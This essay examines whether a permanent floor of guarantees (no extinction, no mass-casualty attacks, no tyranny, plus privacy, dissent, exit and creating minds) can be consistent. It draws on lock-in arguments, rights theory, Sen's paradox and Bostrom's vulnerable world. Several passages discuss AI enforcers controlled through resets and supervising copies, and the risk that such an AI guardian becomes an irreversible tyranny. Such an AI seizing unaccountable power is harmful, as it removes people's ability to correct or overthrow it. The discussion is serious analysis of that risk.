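# Conflicts between permanent catastrophe prevention and permanent freedoms

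## What a permanent floor of guarantees is, and why its items can clash

A permanent floor is a short list of guarantees that a society intends to keep forever, whatever else it decides later. Each guarantee is either a protection against some catastrophe or a freedom. Constitutions and human rights treaties already contain lists like this, but none is permanent, because parliaments repeal clauses, governments ignore them, and conquerors abolish them. The idea of a floor that lasts comes from writing about the world after advanced AI. That literature distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, from artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far more capable than people at nearly every task. If such systems interpreted and enforced a list of guarantees, the list might outlast any state in history.

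The candidate protections are:

- No extinction: humanity and its descendants never destroy themselves.
- No mass-casualty attack: no small group ever uses a technology that lets it kill millions.
- No permanent tyranny: no ruler, human or AI, ever gains a power that nobody can take back.

The candidate freedoms are:

- Privacy: people can live, talk and work without someone watching.
- Dissent: people can criticise the order they live under and try to change it.
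- Exit: people can leave a society and live under other rules.
- The creation of new minds: people can have children and, in time, make digital minds, which run on computers and may have interests of their own.

Published proposals tend to start from either protections against catastrophe or freedoms. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that an ASI in every settled star system enforce respect for property and bans on destroying the universe and on creating astronomical suffering. Bajgar and Horenovsky start from freedoms and would have all AI systems respect negative human rights, which are rights against interference. A floor that most people would accept probably needs both protections and freedoms, but these can clash because the obvious ways of enforcing the protections restrict the freedoms.

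### How advanced AI could make a guarantee permanent

Regimes have historically struggled to make themselves permanent. The Nazi "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Regimes fall because outsiders invade, rulers die, new technology favours new values, or the army changes sides. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove each of these causes and so make lock-in possible. Lock-in is a state of affairs in which values or institutions can no longer change, or almost never do.

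The first step is to preserve information about what the founders meant. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess how its drafters would have applied it to cases they never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would instead store whole minds, either copies of human brains or AI systems that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant. Whenever a hard case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it. Copying also protects against data decay. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. The damage would not be independent if a fire or an earthquake hit a whole data centre, so the copies would have to be kept in many places. Only a worldwide event or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

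The institution must also carry out its goal faithfully. Human officials have their own ambitions, but the institution could in principle staff itself with AI systems that share its goal. Nobody yet knows how to align AI that reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think solving an easier version of the problem would be enough, since human-level systems would suffice and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods while forbidding any rival's faster AI. A system that keeps learning about the world might still slowly change its values. To prevent this drift, the institution could reset its systems often, have less exposed copies supervise more exposed ones, and put each weighty decision to a vote among several fresh copies briefed in different ways. If some question kept splitting the judges, the institution could refuse to consider it. At the extreme it could halt philosophy,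 or technological progress as a whole, though this would seem to conflict with a guarantee of freedom of thought. The three consider this step the least certain in their argument. They know of no credible objection to the possibility of total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift.

The remaining threat is disruption from outside. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten civilisation mainly by darkening the sky for some years, and AI systems with nuclear power could keep running through that. To deal with human opponents, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make their largest assumption, that a single "dominant institution" has uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumber its possible enemies and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person. They suspect it would be enough to keep others from acquiring weapons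 of mass destruction or a rival military, and from settling parts of space outside the institution's control. The institution might also have to stop certain ideas from spreading, though they think this unlikely.

These requirements conflict with the listed freedoms. Searching for hidden weapons programmes reduces privacy, banning unauthorised space travel limits exit, and controlling ideas would end dissent. The institution itself is also the most plausible candidate for the permanent tyranny that the floor is supposed to rule out, although, as the three point out, it could block revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting.

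They claim only that all this is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would do it. Barring encounters with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. Much of that confidence comes from the dominance assumption, because if nobody can challenge an institution, it follows fairly easily that nobody will overthrow it. It is harder to explain how such an institution would arise, and they mostly leave that question open.

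### Whether to fix anything early

A society might want to lock in some guarantees because some failures need to happen only once to do permanent damage. It might also want to avoid leaving its long-term future to chance. If a society has some fixed chance each year of falling into a state it can never leave, it will eventually fall into one, and if it has locked in nothing, chance will decide which. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming locked in. They would prefer institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

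The philosopher William MacAskill has developed this thought furthest. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He defines it more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He offers this as an alternative to designing a utopia, which later generations usually find repellent, and to fixing urgent problems one by one with no idea of where society is going. His provisional list of requirements includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of open futures, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

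Keeping options open mostly means delay. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, recommends preventing autocracies that advanced AI would entrench, delaying any rush for resources in space, and designing new laws and institutions to lapse unless renewed. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who held that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, and Intelsat, the multilateral satellite project, which began under interim agreements that helped bring other countries on board. MacAskill thinks temporary rules suit questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AIs should have. His position therefore combines a small stable core with many laws and institutions that expire. But the core is still a commitment, and under Jefferson's principle it would expire too. Stability and open options also conflict when someone uses an open option to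 try to close the others.

In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib make the opposing case. They think that writers on the far future have neglected economics and political science. Karl Marx, they point out, saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis, but he was wrong because he did not foresee how liberal institutions would respond. They expect markets and democracy to deal with future dangers in a similar way. Prices reflect knowledge that people have but cannot put into words, so even a very capable AI planner might not replace them. Public goods are the cheapest way for leaders to win support when they need half the electorate. Elections also correct errors, because voters can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this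 ability to correct errors will be more valuable in the far future, when people will be less sure which policies work and a ruler might live for centuries.

They reply to the lock-in argument that no dominant institution has ever existed, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights are devices for preventing one. They see little reason for the many groups in a plural society to hand all their power to a single body, when contracts and legislation already let these groups bind themselves for shorter periods while giving up less. This is a good objection to the claim that consent would produce a dominant institution, but a weaker one to the possibility that one side wins a race to superintelligence.

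Goldstein and Salib also suspect that some plans for keeping options open are less liberal than they sound. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord once proposed a "long reflection", a safe period, perhaps of centuries, in which humanity would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. At 3% growth, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to finish reflecting before its economy changed that much would have to forbid even modest growth. Goldstein and Salib also imagine a virtuous clique whose coup has a 20% chance of producing a society worth half of the best possible, and compare it with liberal institutions that would certainly reach 45%. The coup is worth only 10% in expectation, yet it alone could reach MacAskill's threshold for viatopia. The example shows a flaw in his formal definition, but it is a weaker objection to his practical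 advice, in which preventing autocracy is near the top.

The two camps are closer than the titles suggest, because Goldstein and Salib would also put many rules beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. For example, they would consider capping the AI share of the vote or limiting how fast AIs reproduce, because anyone who can cheaply make AI voters that share their opinions can buy an election. The camps disagree about how many rules should be protected this way and how hard they should be to change.

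Their argument is less useful on mass-casualty technology. They mention the vulnerable world hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that civilisation will almost certainly be devastated at some level of technology unless policing and global governance become far stronger. They take some hope from it, reasoning that if ordinary citizens gain access to powerful weapons, rulers have more reason to share wealth with them. Sharing wealth works with citizens who want something a ruler can give, but not with someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

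### Why permanence changes an ordinary trade-off

Most policy trades a little of one good for a little of another. A city that forbids random searches accepts that its police will miss some crimes, and if they miss too many, it can change the rule next year. But over an unlimited future, even a small yearly risk of catastrophe makes one almost certain eventually if the risk never falls. Suppose a society protects privacy so fully that it faces a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that ends it. Its chance of surviving *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is 37% after 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.01% only delays the decline, so that the chance of survival falls to 37% after 10,000 years instead of 1,000.

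A risk that keeps falling behaves quite differently. Let it start at 1% in the first century and halve in every century after that. The chance of surviving for all time is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.0025) × … ≈ 98%.

The risks never add up to more than 2%, however long the future lasts. Ord used a slower decline in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that *What is existential security* quotes. If the risk starts at 1% a century and shrinks by a tenth each century, humanity has just over a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. At a constant 1%, it would last about 100 centuries on average. Ord calls the total risk a "risk budget" for humanity to spread over all future generations.

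The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give the exact condition in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They define the hazard rate as the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. If *H* is the hazard rate summed over the whole future, the chance that catastrophe never comes is e to the power −*H*, which is above zero only when *H* is finite. In an endless future, the hazard rate therefore has to fall fast enough to keep its sum finite. A risk of 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on falls too slowly, so catastrophe is certain eventually, although the chance of surviving the first million years is about 91%. If the future is finite, a constant risk can also be low enough. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year for a trillion years, which adds up to about 1%. That is an extraordinary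 standard for any human institution. A footnote to Forethought's nightwatchman proposal sets a similar one, requiring the expected number of failures across the whole future to be far below one.

The same arithmetic applies to whoever enforces the floor. A society might hand its security to a guardian, a single enforcer strong enough to overrule everyone else. If the risk of catastrophe then follows the halving path, the society has a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But if the guardian also has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming irreversibly oppressive, the chance that the society is both alive and free after 1,000 years is 0.98 × 0.37, or 36%. Without a guardian, at a constant 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, it was 37%. With the guardian, the main risk is oppression instead of catastrophe. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured either risk, but whatever the exact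 figures, a society can remain both safe and free permanently only if both risks keep falling.

"Beyond recall" matters because tyrannies have so far ended. If a free society turns oppressive at a rate *a* per year and an oppressive one recovers at a rate *b*, the long-run share of time spent in freedom is *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 2%, so that an oppressive spell lasts fifty years on average, the share is 95%. If *b* is zero, the share is zero, however small *a* is. Extinction has a recovery rate of zero, while tyranny has had a positive one because rebels, rivals and foreign armies brought rulers down. Old age seems to have mattered less. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would add only four years to the average dictator's time in power. Loyal AI soldiers and officials would remove the threat from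 rebels, rivals and foreign armies. Machinery that could keep a guarantee in place forever could therefore also keep a corrupted version in place forever.

Elections and separated powers help a society correct its errors. They keep the recovery rate up, which may be the best thing a society can do against tyranny, but they can help against extinction only before it happens, since no voters would be left to correct the mistake.

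There are some grounds for hope that the hazard of catastrophe could fall. Ord notes that good institutions lower the risk in many centuries at once, and that the supply of dangerous new inventions may run out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, which could make risk rise and then fall as technology advances. They acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted this turn towards safety without defending it strongly. In their model, a society that freezes its technology while the hazard is still above zero is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. This counts against freezing technology to keep values from drifting, unless the risk is already close to zero.

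The risk of oppression is harder to judge. Society takes the risk of a flaw in the guardian's original design only once, but further risk accumulates with every software update, every change in who gives the orders, and every amendment to the rules. Preventing these changes would lower the risk, but it would also leave people unable to correct a floor that turned out to be wrong.

The conflicts that follow from all this are these:

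- Preventing every mass-casualty attack may require monitoring that leaves people little or no privacy.
- An enforcer strong enough to prevent every catastrophe is strong enough to become a permanent tyranny.
- People who leave for distant stars may travel beyond the region where any enforcer can stop a violation in time, so a full right of exit weakens every protection.
- An unlimited freedom to create minds lets those who can afford the most copies crowd out everyone else's resources and votes, while any limit on it gives someone power over who may have descendants.
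- A charter that nobody can amend overrides the dissent of all later generations, and a charter that they can amend guarantees nothing forever.

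## When a set of guarantees is consistent

Some of the conflicts just listed might disappear with a better sensor or a better-worded clause, while others might survive any invention or redrafting. Telling them apart requires an exact definition of consistency. Call a complete history of the future a world, and call a world feasible if the laws of nature, the available resources and the technology that people could develop all permit it. Each guarantee holds throughout some feasible worlds and fails at some point in the rest. A set of guarantees is consistent if at least one feasible world lies in all of the groups where they hold. If K(*g*) is the set of feasible worlds in which guarantee *g* holds, then *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are consistent exactly when

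K(*g*₁) ∩ K(*g*₂) ∩ … ∩ K(*g*ₙ) ≠ ∅.

This test is weak because almost any list of guarantees could hold in a world where nobody ever wants to hurt anyone, and no founder could count on living in such a world. A more demanding test requires institutions under which every guarantee holds however people choose to use their freedoms. A set that passes is robustly consistent. Even good institutions can fail through bad luck, so a practical version would require the guarantees to hold with a specified probability. For example, if each of seven guarantees has at most a 2% chance of ever failing, the chance that all seven hold forever is at least 86%.

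Adding a guarantee can shrink, but never enlarge, the set of worlds in which the whole floor holds, so checking the guarantees two at a time is not enough. The three protections and four freedoms listed earlier form 21 pairs and 99 larger combinations, and any of the larger combinations could be inconsistent even if every pair inside it is consistent.

### Logic, technology and time

Some guarantees contradict each other in their wording. A guarantee that anyone may publish anything cannot hold alongside a guarantee that nobody may publish instructions for making a plague. No invention can reconcile the two, so the text has to change. *The Construction of Rights* (Dowding and van Hees 2003) gives a more ordinary example, in which one person claims a right to free speech, another claims a right not to suffer abuse, and the first wants to verbally abuse the second. Somebody has to decide whether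 the right to free speech covers that abuse.

Other conflicts depend on technology. Privacy at home was easy to combine with preventing nuclear attacks as long as a bomb required a large enrichment plant. It would be much harder to combine with preventing pandemics if anyone could make a dangerous virus in a kitchen. A sensor that detected the virus from the street and revealed nothing else might make the two compatible again. The founders of a permanent floor therefore have to consider existing technology and any that might arrive later.

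Guarantees can also be consistent at the founding and conflict later. Suppose a floor includes a power cap, a limit on the share of total power that any one actor may hold, and also lets people sell or give away whatever they own. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) described a society that starts from whatever distribution of wealth its members think just. Many of them freely pay to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who becomes far richer than the original distribution allowed. Nozick concluded that nobody can maintain such a pattern of wealth without continually interfering in people's lives. He allowed that some very weak patterns might survive free exchange. A generous power cap could be one of them, but only while nobody's holdings came near the limit. The constant yearly risks discussed earlier also defeat a guarantee only over time.

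### Three guarantees that fail only together

A small example shows how a conflict can escape a check of every pair. Take these three guarantees:

- Detection: no one can build a world-ending weapon undetected.
- Home privacy: no one monitors anyone at home.
- Fabrication: anyone may own a general-purpose fabricator, a machine that makes almost any object from a design file, and use it at home.

Assume that a fabricator can make a world-ending weapon out of ordinary materials, that nothing outside the house gives the work away, and that ordinary household tools cannot do the job. Each pair is then compatible:

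| Guarantees that hold | How a society could keep them | Guarantee that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and home privacy | Allow fabricators only in supervised workshops | Fabrication |
| Detection and fabrication | Monitor every home that has a fabricator | Home privacy |
| Home privacy and fabrication | Leave owners alone with their machines | Detection |

The three guarantees cannot all hold at once. If people have fabricators at home and nobody monitors them there, somebody could build the weapon undetected. The conflict remains even if everyone is peaceful, because the detection guarantee concerns what people could do.

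Dropping any one of the guarantees restores consistency, so the contradiction is no reason to blame one more than another. An official who argues that security leaves no alternative to cameras in the home has assumed that the fabricators will stay. Somebody who wants to keep all three guarantees has to reject one of the assumptions behind the contradiction. If the weapon required one rare ingredient, inspectors could watch the people who sell that ingredient. The fabricator might also check each design itself and report only forbidden ones, though people would dispute whether this was monitoring and whether a machine that refused some designs was still general-purpose.

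A society could easily arrive at this contradiction one step at a time. One generation might adopt detection and home privacy, which are compatible. A later one might then add a freedom to own tools after checking it against each older guarantee separately.

### Steiner's case for rights that cannot collide

Philosophers ask a similar question about rights. Dowding and van Hees call a system of rights compossible to the extent that everyone can exercise their rights without creating conflicting duties. Duties matter because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person has a claim that another do something exactly when the other has a duty to do it.

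The political philosopher Hillel Steiner argued in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that any genuine set of rights must be compossible. Rights let people who disagree about whose aims matter more settle disputes without comparing those aims. Schmidtz (1996), in *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights*, likens them to traffic rules, which give one driver the right of way without implying that the other's destination is less important. If both drivers had the right of way, somebody would have to compare their destinations. Steiner's standard is close to robust consistency because, as Schmidtz notes, people with compossible rights could not make those rights conflict even if they tried.

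To find out which rights meet this standard, Steiner distinguished vested liberties from naked ones. Other people's duties fully protect a vested liberty but only partly protect a naked one. For example, anyone may use a public telephone, but somebody else may reach it first. A duty is unreliable if fulfilling it requires a naked liberty. Schmidtz gives the example of a florist who owes one person a delivery of flowers and a rental agency the immediate return of the delivery van, and cannot do both.

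Steiner avoids such conflicts by defining each right as control over a particular physical thing at a particular time. If no two people ever control the same thing at once, and each duty draws only on its own resources, no duty can prevent another from being fulfilled. Steiner thought this separation both necessary and sufficient for compossibility. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) agrees that it is sufficient but not that it is necessary, since two actions can overlap physically without preventing each other, as when two people read by the same lamp.

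Privacy at home fits Steiner's scheme fairly well, because a home is a physical thing with an occupant, but a guarantee against extinction fits badly, because it specifies a result and not what anyone must do to secure it. Steiner would translate the guarantee into specific acts, just as he would translate a duty to make a patient comfortable into a duty to bring a pillow and help the patient sit up on request. The guarantee would become a list of forbidden materials and machines. That list could be consistent with privacy and still fail to stop a weapon its drafters had not imagined.

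Dowding and van Hees think the drawbacks of Steiner's precision outweigh its benefits. On his account, they argue, a person is free to post a letter in two minutes' time only if nobody else could use the same mailbox at that moment, so almost nobody would have any freedom beyond the next few seconds. They also point out that a dictator could easily create compossible rights by assigning every right to herself. A guardian could make a floor consistent in the same way, so consistency alone does not make a floor good.

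Schmidtz asks whether rights need to be compossible (able to be respected together) from the start. Judges refine rights and discover which conflicts are worth fixing, much as children learn never to lie and later learn exceptions as awkward cases come up. This is a sensible description of ordinary law, but it is less useful for a permanent floor, because the judges would need the power to revise the guarantees, and nobody could learn from a first conflict that ended in extinction.

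### Waldron's reply

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the demand for compossibility. In "Rights in Conflict" (1989), he treats a right as based on an interest important enough to impose duties on others. One interest can support many duties. For example, the interest in not being tortured supports a duty not to torture, but also duties to teach people that torture is wrong, to watch for it, and to improve the conditions in which it is likely. Human rights bodies reason similarly. *The Structure of Human Rights* (Phillips, 2020) describes their usual practice of deriving from each right duties to respect, protect and fulfil it.

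With so many duties, some will clash. *A Review of Hillel Steiner's An Essay on Rights* argues against basing rights on interests for this reason, because interests conflict and rights would then conflict too. Waldron accepts that rights conflict. In a passage that Dowding and van Hees quote, he writes that when people say this, they really mean that "the duties they imply are not compossible". A police force with one free detective cannot investigate two complaints at once, but both victims still have a right to protection.

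Waldron's approach helps show where a set of guarantees conflicts. Duties of restraint never clash, because everybody can refrain from building weapons and from spying at the same time. A code of purely negative rights, like the one Bajgar and Horenovsky propose for AI systems, is therefore consistent as long as it only forbids things. Conflict begins when somebody also has a duty to make sure others comply. An inspector's duty to find weapons can conflict with the duty to stay out of people's homes. A permanent guarantee requires a result, so somebody will usually have to enforce it.

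When two duties conflict, someone will fail to fulfil one of them, so a set of minimum guarantees that requires both fails by its own standard. The conflict does not prove that either of the rights behind those duties is unreal.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Freedoms that look purely personal can also conflict with a promise that sounds harmless. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from choices that ought to belong to one person, such as whether to have pink walls or to sleep on one's back, however nosy the neighbours are. He considered rules that turn everybody's preferences into a social ranking with a best option, and asked whether any such rule could meet three conditions:

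- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever preferences people have.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have a pair of outcomes that society ranks as they do, whatever anyone else prefers.

Sen proved that no rule meets all three. In his example, a society of two people, Prude and Lewd, has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go unread. From best to worst, their rankings are:

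- Prude: nobody reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads.
- Lewd: Prude reads, Lewd reads, nobody reads.

The contradiction takes three steps.

1. Prude decides whether he reads the book or nobody does, so society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd decides whether he reads it or nobody does, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle society ranks it higher.

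Society therefore ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", so whichever outcome it picks, it ranks another one higher.

In this example, the two people's pairs share one outcome. Geist (2009), in slides also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, works through the other cases. If both people have the right to decide the same pair, their decisions conflict whenever they disagree about it. If the pairs share no outcome, the first person might decide between *x* and *y* and the second between *z* and *w*. Suppose the first ranks the outcomes *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Their rights place *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. Both prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, so the social ranking is again circular.

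The philosopher Allan Gibbard found a version that does not need the Pareto principle. As Dowding and van Hees explain, he let each person decide between any two outcomes that differ only in that person's own affairs. Suppose two people each have a copy of the book. The first wants to read it only if the second does, and the second wants to read it only if the first does not. In every outcome, one of them would rather switch, so no outcome is best.

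Gibbard's own solution to Sen's paradox is to let people waive their rights. If both insist on their rights, Lewd reads the book, which is Prude's worst outcome. As Geist points out, Prude does better by giving up his right not to read. The two could sign a contract that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, identifies such alienable rights as the essence of Gibbard's approach. The approach is less helpful if the founders of a floor want to prevent people from ever signing away their privacy or their right to leave. The contract could also be hard to enforce, because Prude would be tempted to pretend to read, and checking might require someone to watch him at home.

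Nozick objected to the way Sen modelled rights. He thought that a person who exercises a right fixes some feature of the world, and that society then chooses among the remaining outcomes. If someone with a right to live in New York or Massachusetts chooses Massachusetts, society no longer needs to consider outcomes in which that person lives in New York. In the book example, Lewd reads and Prude does not, even though both would have preferred Prude to read. Nozick's approach avoids the circular ranking by giving up the Pareto principle, and Dowding and van Hees say that Sen would relax the same condition. But Nozick simply asserts that individual rights are compossible, meaning that they can all be exercised together, so his reply cannot establish that the guarantees on a floor are compossible.

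The economists Hillinger and Lapham proposed that liberalism should not favour free choice by default once a choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, answered that such a liberalism would defend a freedom only as long as nobody objected, and called it an "empty box". A guarantee of dissent that lapsed whenever someone objected would be equally empty. Redefining freedom does not necessarily remove the problem either. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, derived a version of the paradox for republican freedom, which roughly means that nobody has arbitrary power over anyone else. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that the conflict can remain even when people understand the same events differently.

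Prude's and Lewd's freedoms are consistent with each other, since there is a feasible world in which Lewd reads and Prude does not. The contradiction appears only when society also promises, for every possible set of preferences, never to choose an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. A floor can leave out that promise, and it does not need to rank every outcome because it only excludes some of them. The theorem therefore does not prove that privacy conflicts with preventing catastrophe, or that a liberal floor is impossible, but it suggests that a society with permanent freedoms may sometimes have to accept an outcome when everyone in it would prefer another.

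### Narrower rights and justified breaches

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker lost in a mountain blizzard who finds an empty cabin. To survive, the hiker breaks in, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture. Almost everyone agrees that this is permissible, but philosophers disagree about what has happened to the owner's right.

On the specification view, the owner's right always contained an exception for emergencies, so the owner never had a right against someone in such danger. On the infringement view, the owner had the full right and the hiker was justified in overriding it. This explains why the hiker seems to owe the owner compensation, as Feinberg thought. A defender of specification can reply that the duty to pay is another clause of the right, so that strangers may enter to save their lives if they pay afterwards.

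Specifying a guarantee means rewriting it so that it holds in more worlds, which can make an inconsistent set consistent under the earlier definition. Infringing a guarantee means leaving it unchanged and accepting a world in which it sometimes fails.

Specification is tidier, but it requires someone to write the exceptions. Schmidtz argues that people usually work out the exact description of a right by resolving a dispute, so they don't have it when the dispute arises. In *Steiner's Trilemma*, Rivera López (1995) objects that Steiner leaves no room for overriding rights, even in conflicts where overriding one is the only plausible solution. The cabin case seems to be such a conflict, unless one accepts that the owner's right had an exception from the beginning.

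Ordinary courts can work with either view, because they can add exceptions as new cases come up. The choice matters much more for a guarantee that nobody can revise. With specification, the founders would have to write every exception in advance. If the privacy clause had no exception for weapons searches, the police might have to let a known plotter finish building a weapon. If the clause allowed monitoring "where necessary to prevent mass deaths", a government that judged cameras necessary could install one in every room and claim it had never broken the guarantee. Unless the clause also required compensation, the government would owe the occupants nothing and would have little reason to look for a less intrusive method.

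If entering a home counted as an infringement, the government would have to admit that it was breaking a guarantee. It would owe the occupants a justification and some compensation, and it would have a reason to develop detectors that work without anyone entering a home. But the guarantee would no longer hold in full, and somebody would need the authority to decide when a breach was justified, either by ranking the guarantees strictly or by weighing them against each other. If nobody could revise the guarantee or overrule that decision-maker, their judgement would in practice replace the text.

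Infringing a guarantee and compensating people afterwards also works better for some guarantees than for others. A government can compensate a household for a search, but nobody could compensate anyone for human extinction, and the subjects of a permanent tyranny could not make their ruler pay. The founders could not rely on repairing a breach of these protections later, so they would have to get the wording right at the start.

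## Whether preventing mass-casualty attacks requires watching everyone

The household fabricator was an invented example, but the worry behind it is serious. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what a civilisation would have to do if some invention let almost anyone destroy a city, and part of his answer is to monitor everybody in real time. His claim is conditional, although many readers take the paper as a proposal to build such a system. Whether it justifies giving up privacy depends on several premises, each of which could be wrong.

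### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot un-invent a technology, and he thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck.

Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and others would have found the secret anyway. No government could have removed all the metal and glass. Even if only a tiny fraction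 of people wanted to blow up a city, they would probably have destroyed hundreds of cities.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

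- Limited policing: states cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of people strongly oppose it.
- Limited global governance: nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

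He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- "Easy nukes": individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction.
- "Safe first strike": powerful states can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it.
- "Worse global warming": a great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating.
- "Surprising strangelets": a technology causes a disaster that nobody intended, such as a physics experiment that converts the planet into a strange form of matter.

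The argument for watching everyone rests mainly on "easy nukes", weapons of mass destruction that individuals or small groups could make. Governments can usually deal with polluters after the fact, and a state that controls its own citizens perfectly can still attack its neighbours. Bostrom suggests that stronger domestic control could make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states good at taxing and conscripting people.

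Nick Bostrom describes four ways a society could respond to a vulnerability: restricting technology, changing people's motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, or building effective global governance. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours delaying especially dangerous research.

Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and the number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one and 10,000. Halving the number of willing attackers then makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That gap spans about 0.3 of one tenfold range out of four, or 7.5% of cases, which is consistent with Bostrom's rough estimate of 5% or 10%. He finds it plausible that more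 than one person in a million is a willing attacker whom no threat can deter. In a population of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

This leaves policing and global governance. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, both might be necessary, because a single state that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone else.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. Its cameras and microphones point in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the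 system sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer to explain or can dispatch an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until investigators need them, and both people and software monitor the officers.

Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is roughly $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks it could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. He also warns that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and people who believed everything they did was recorded might become bland and conventional. He says little more about these dangers because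 he considers them well known.

He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. If it might be true, there is a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, meaning a reason that counts in favour but that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, and he gives no overall verdict. He told Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*).

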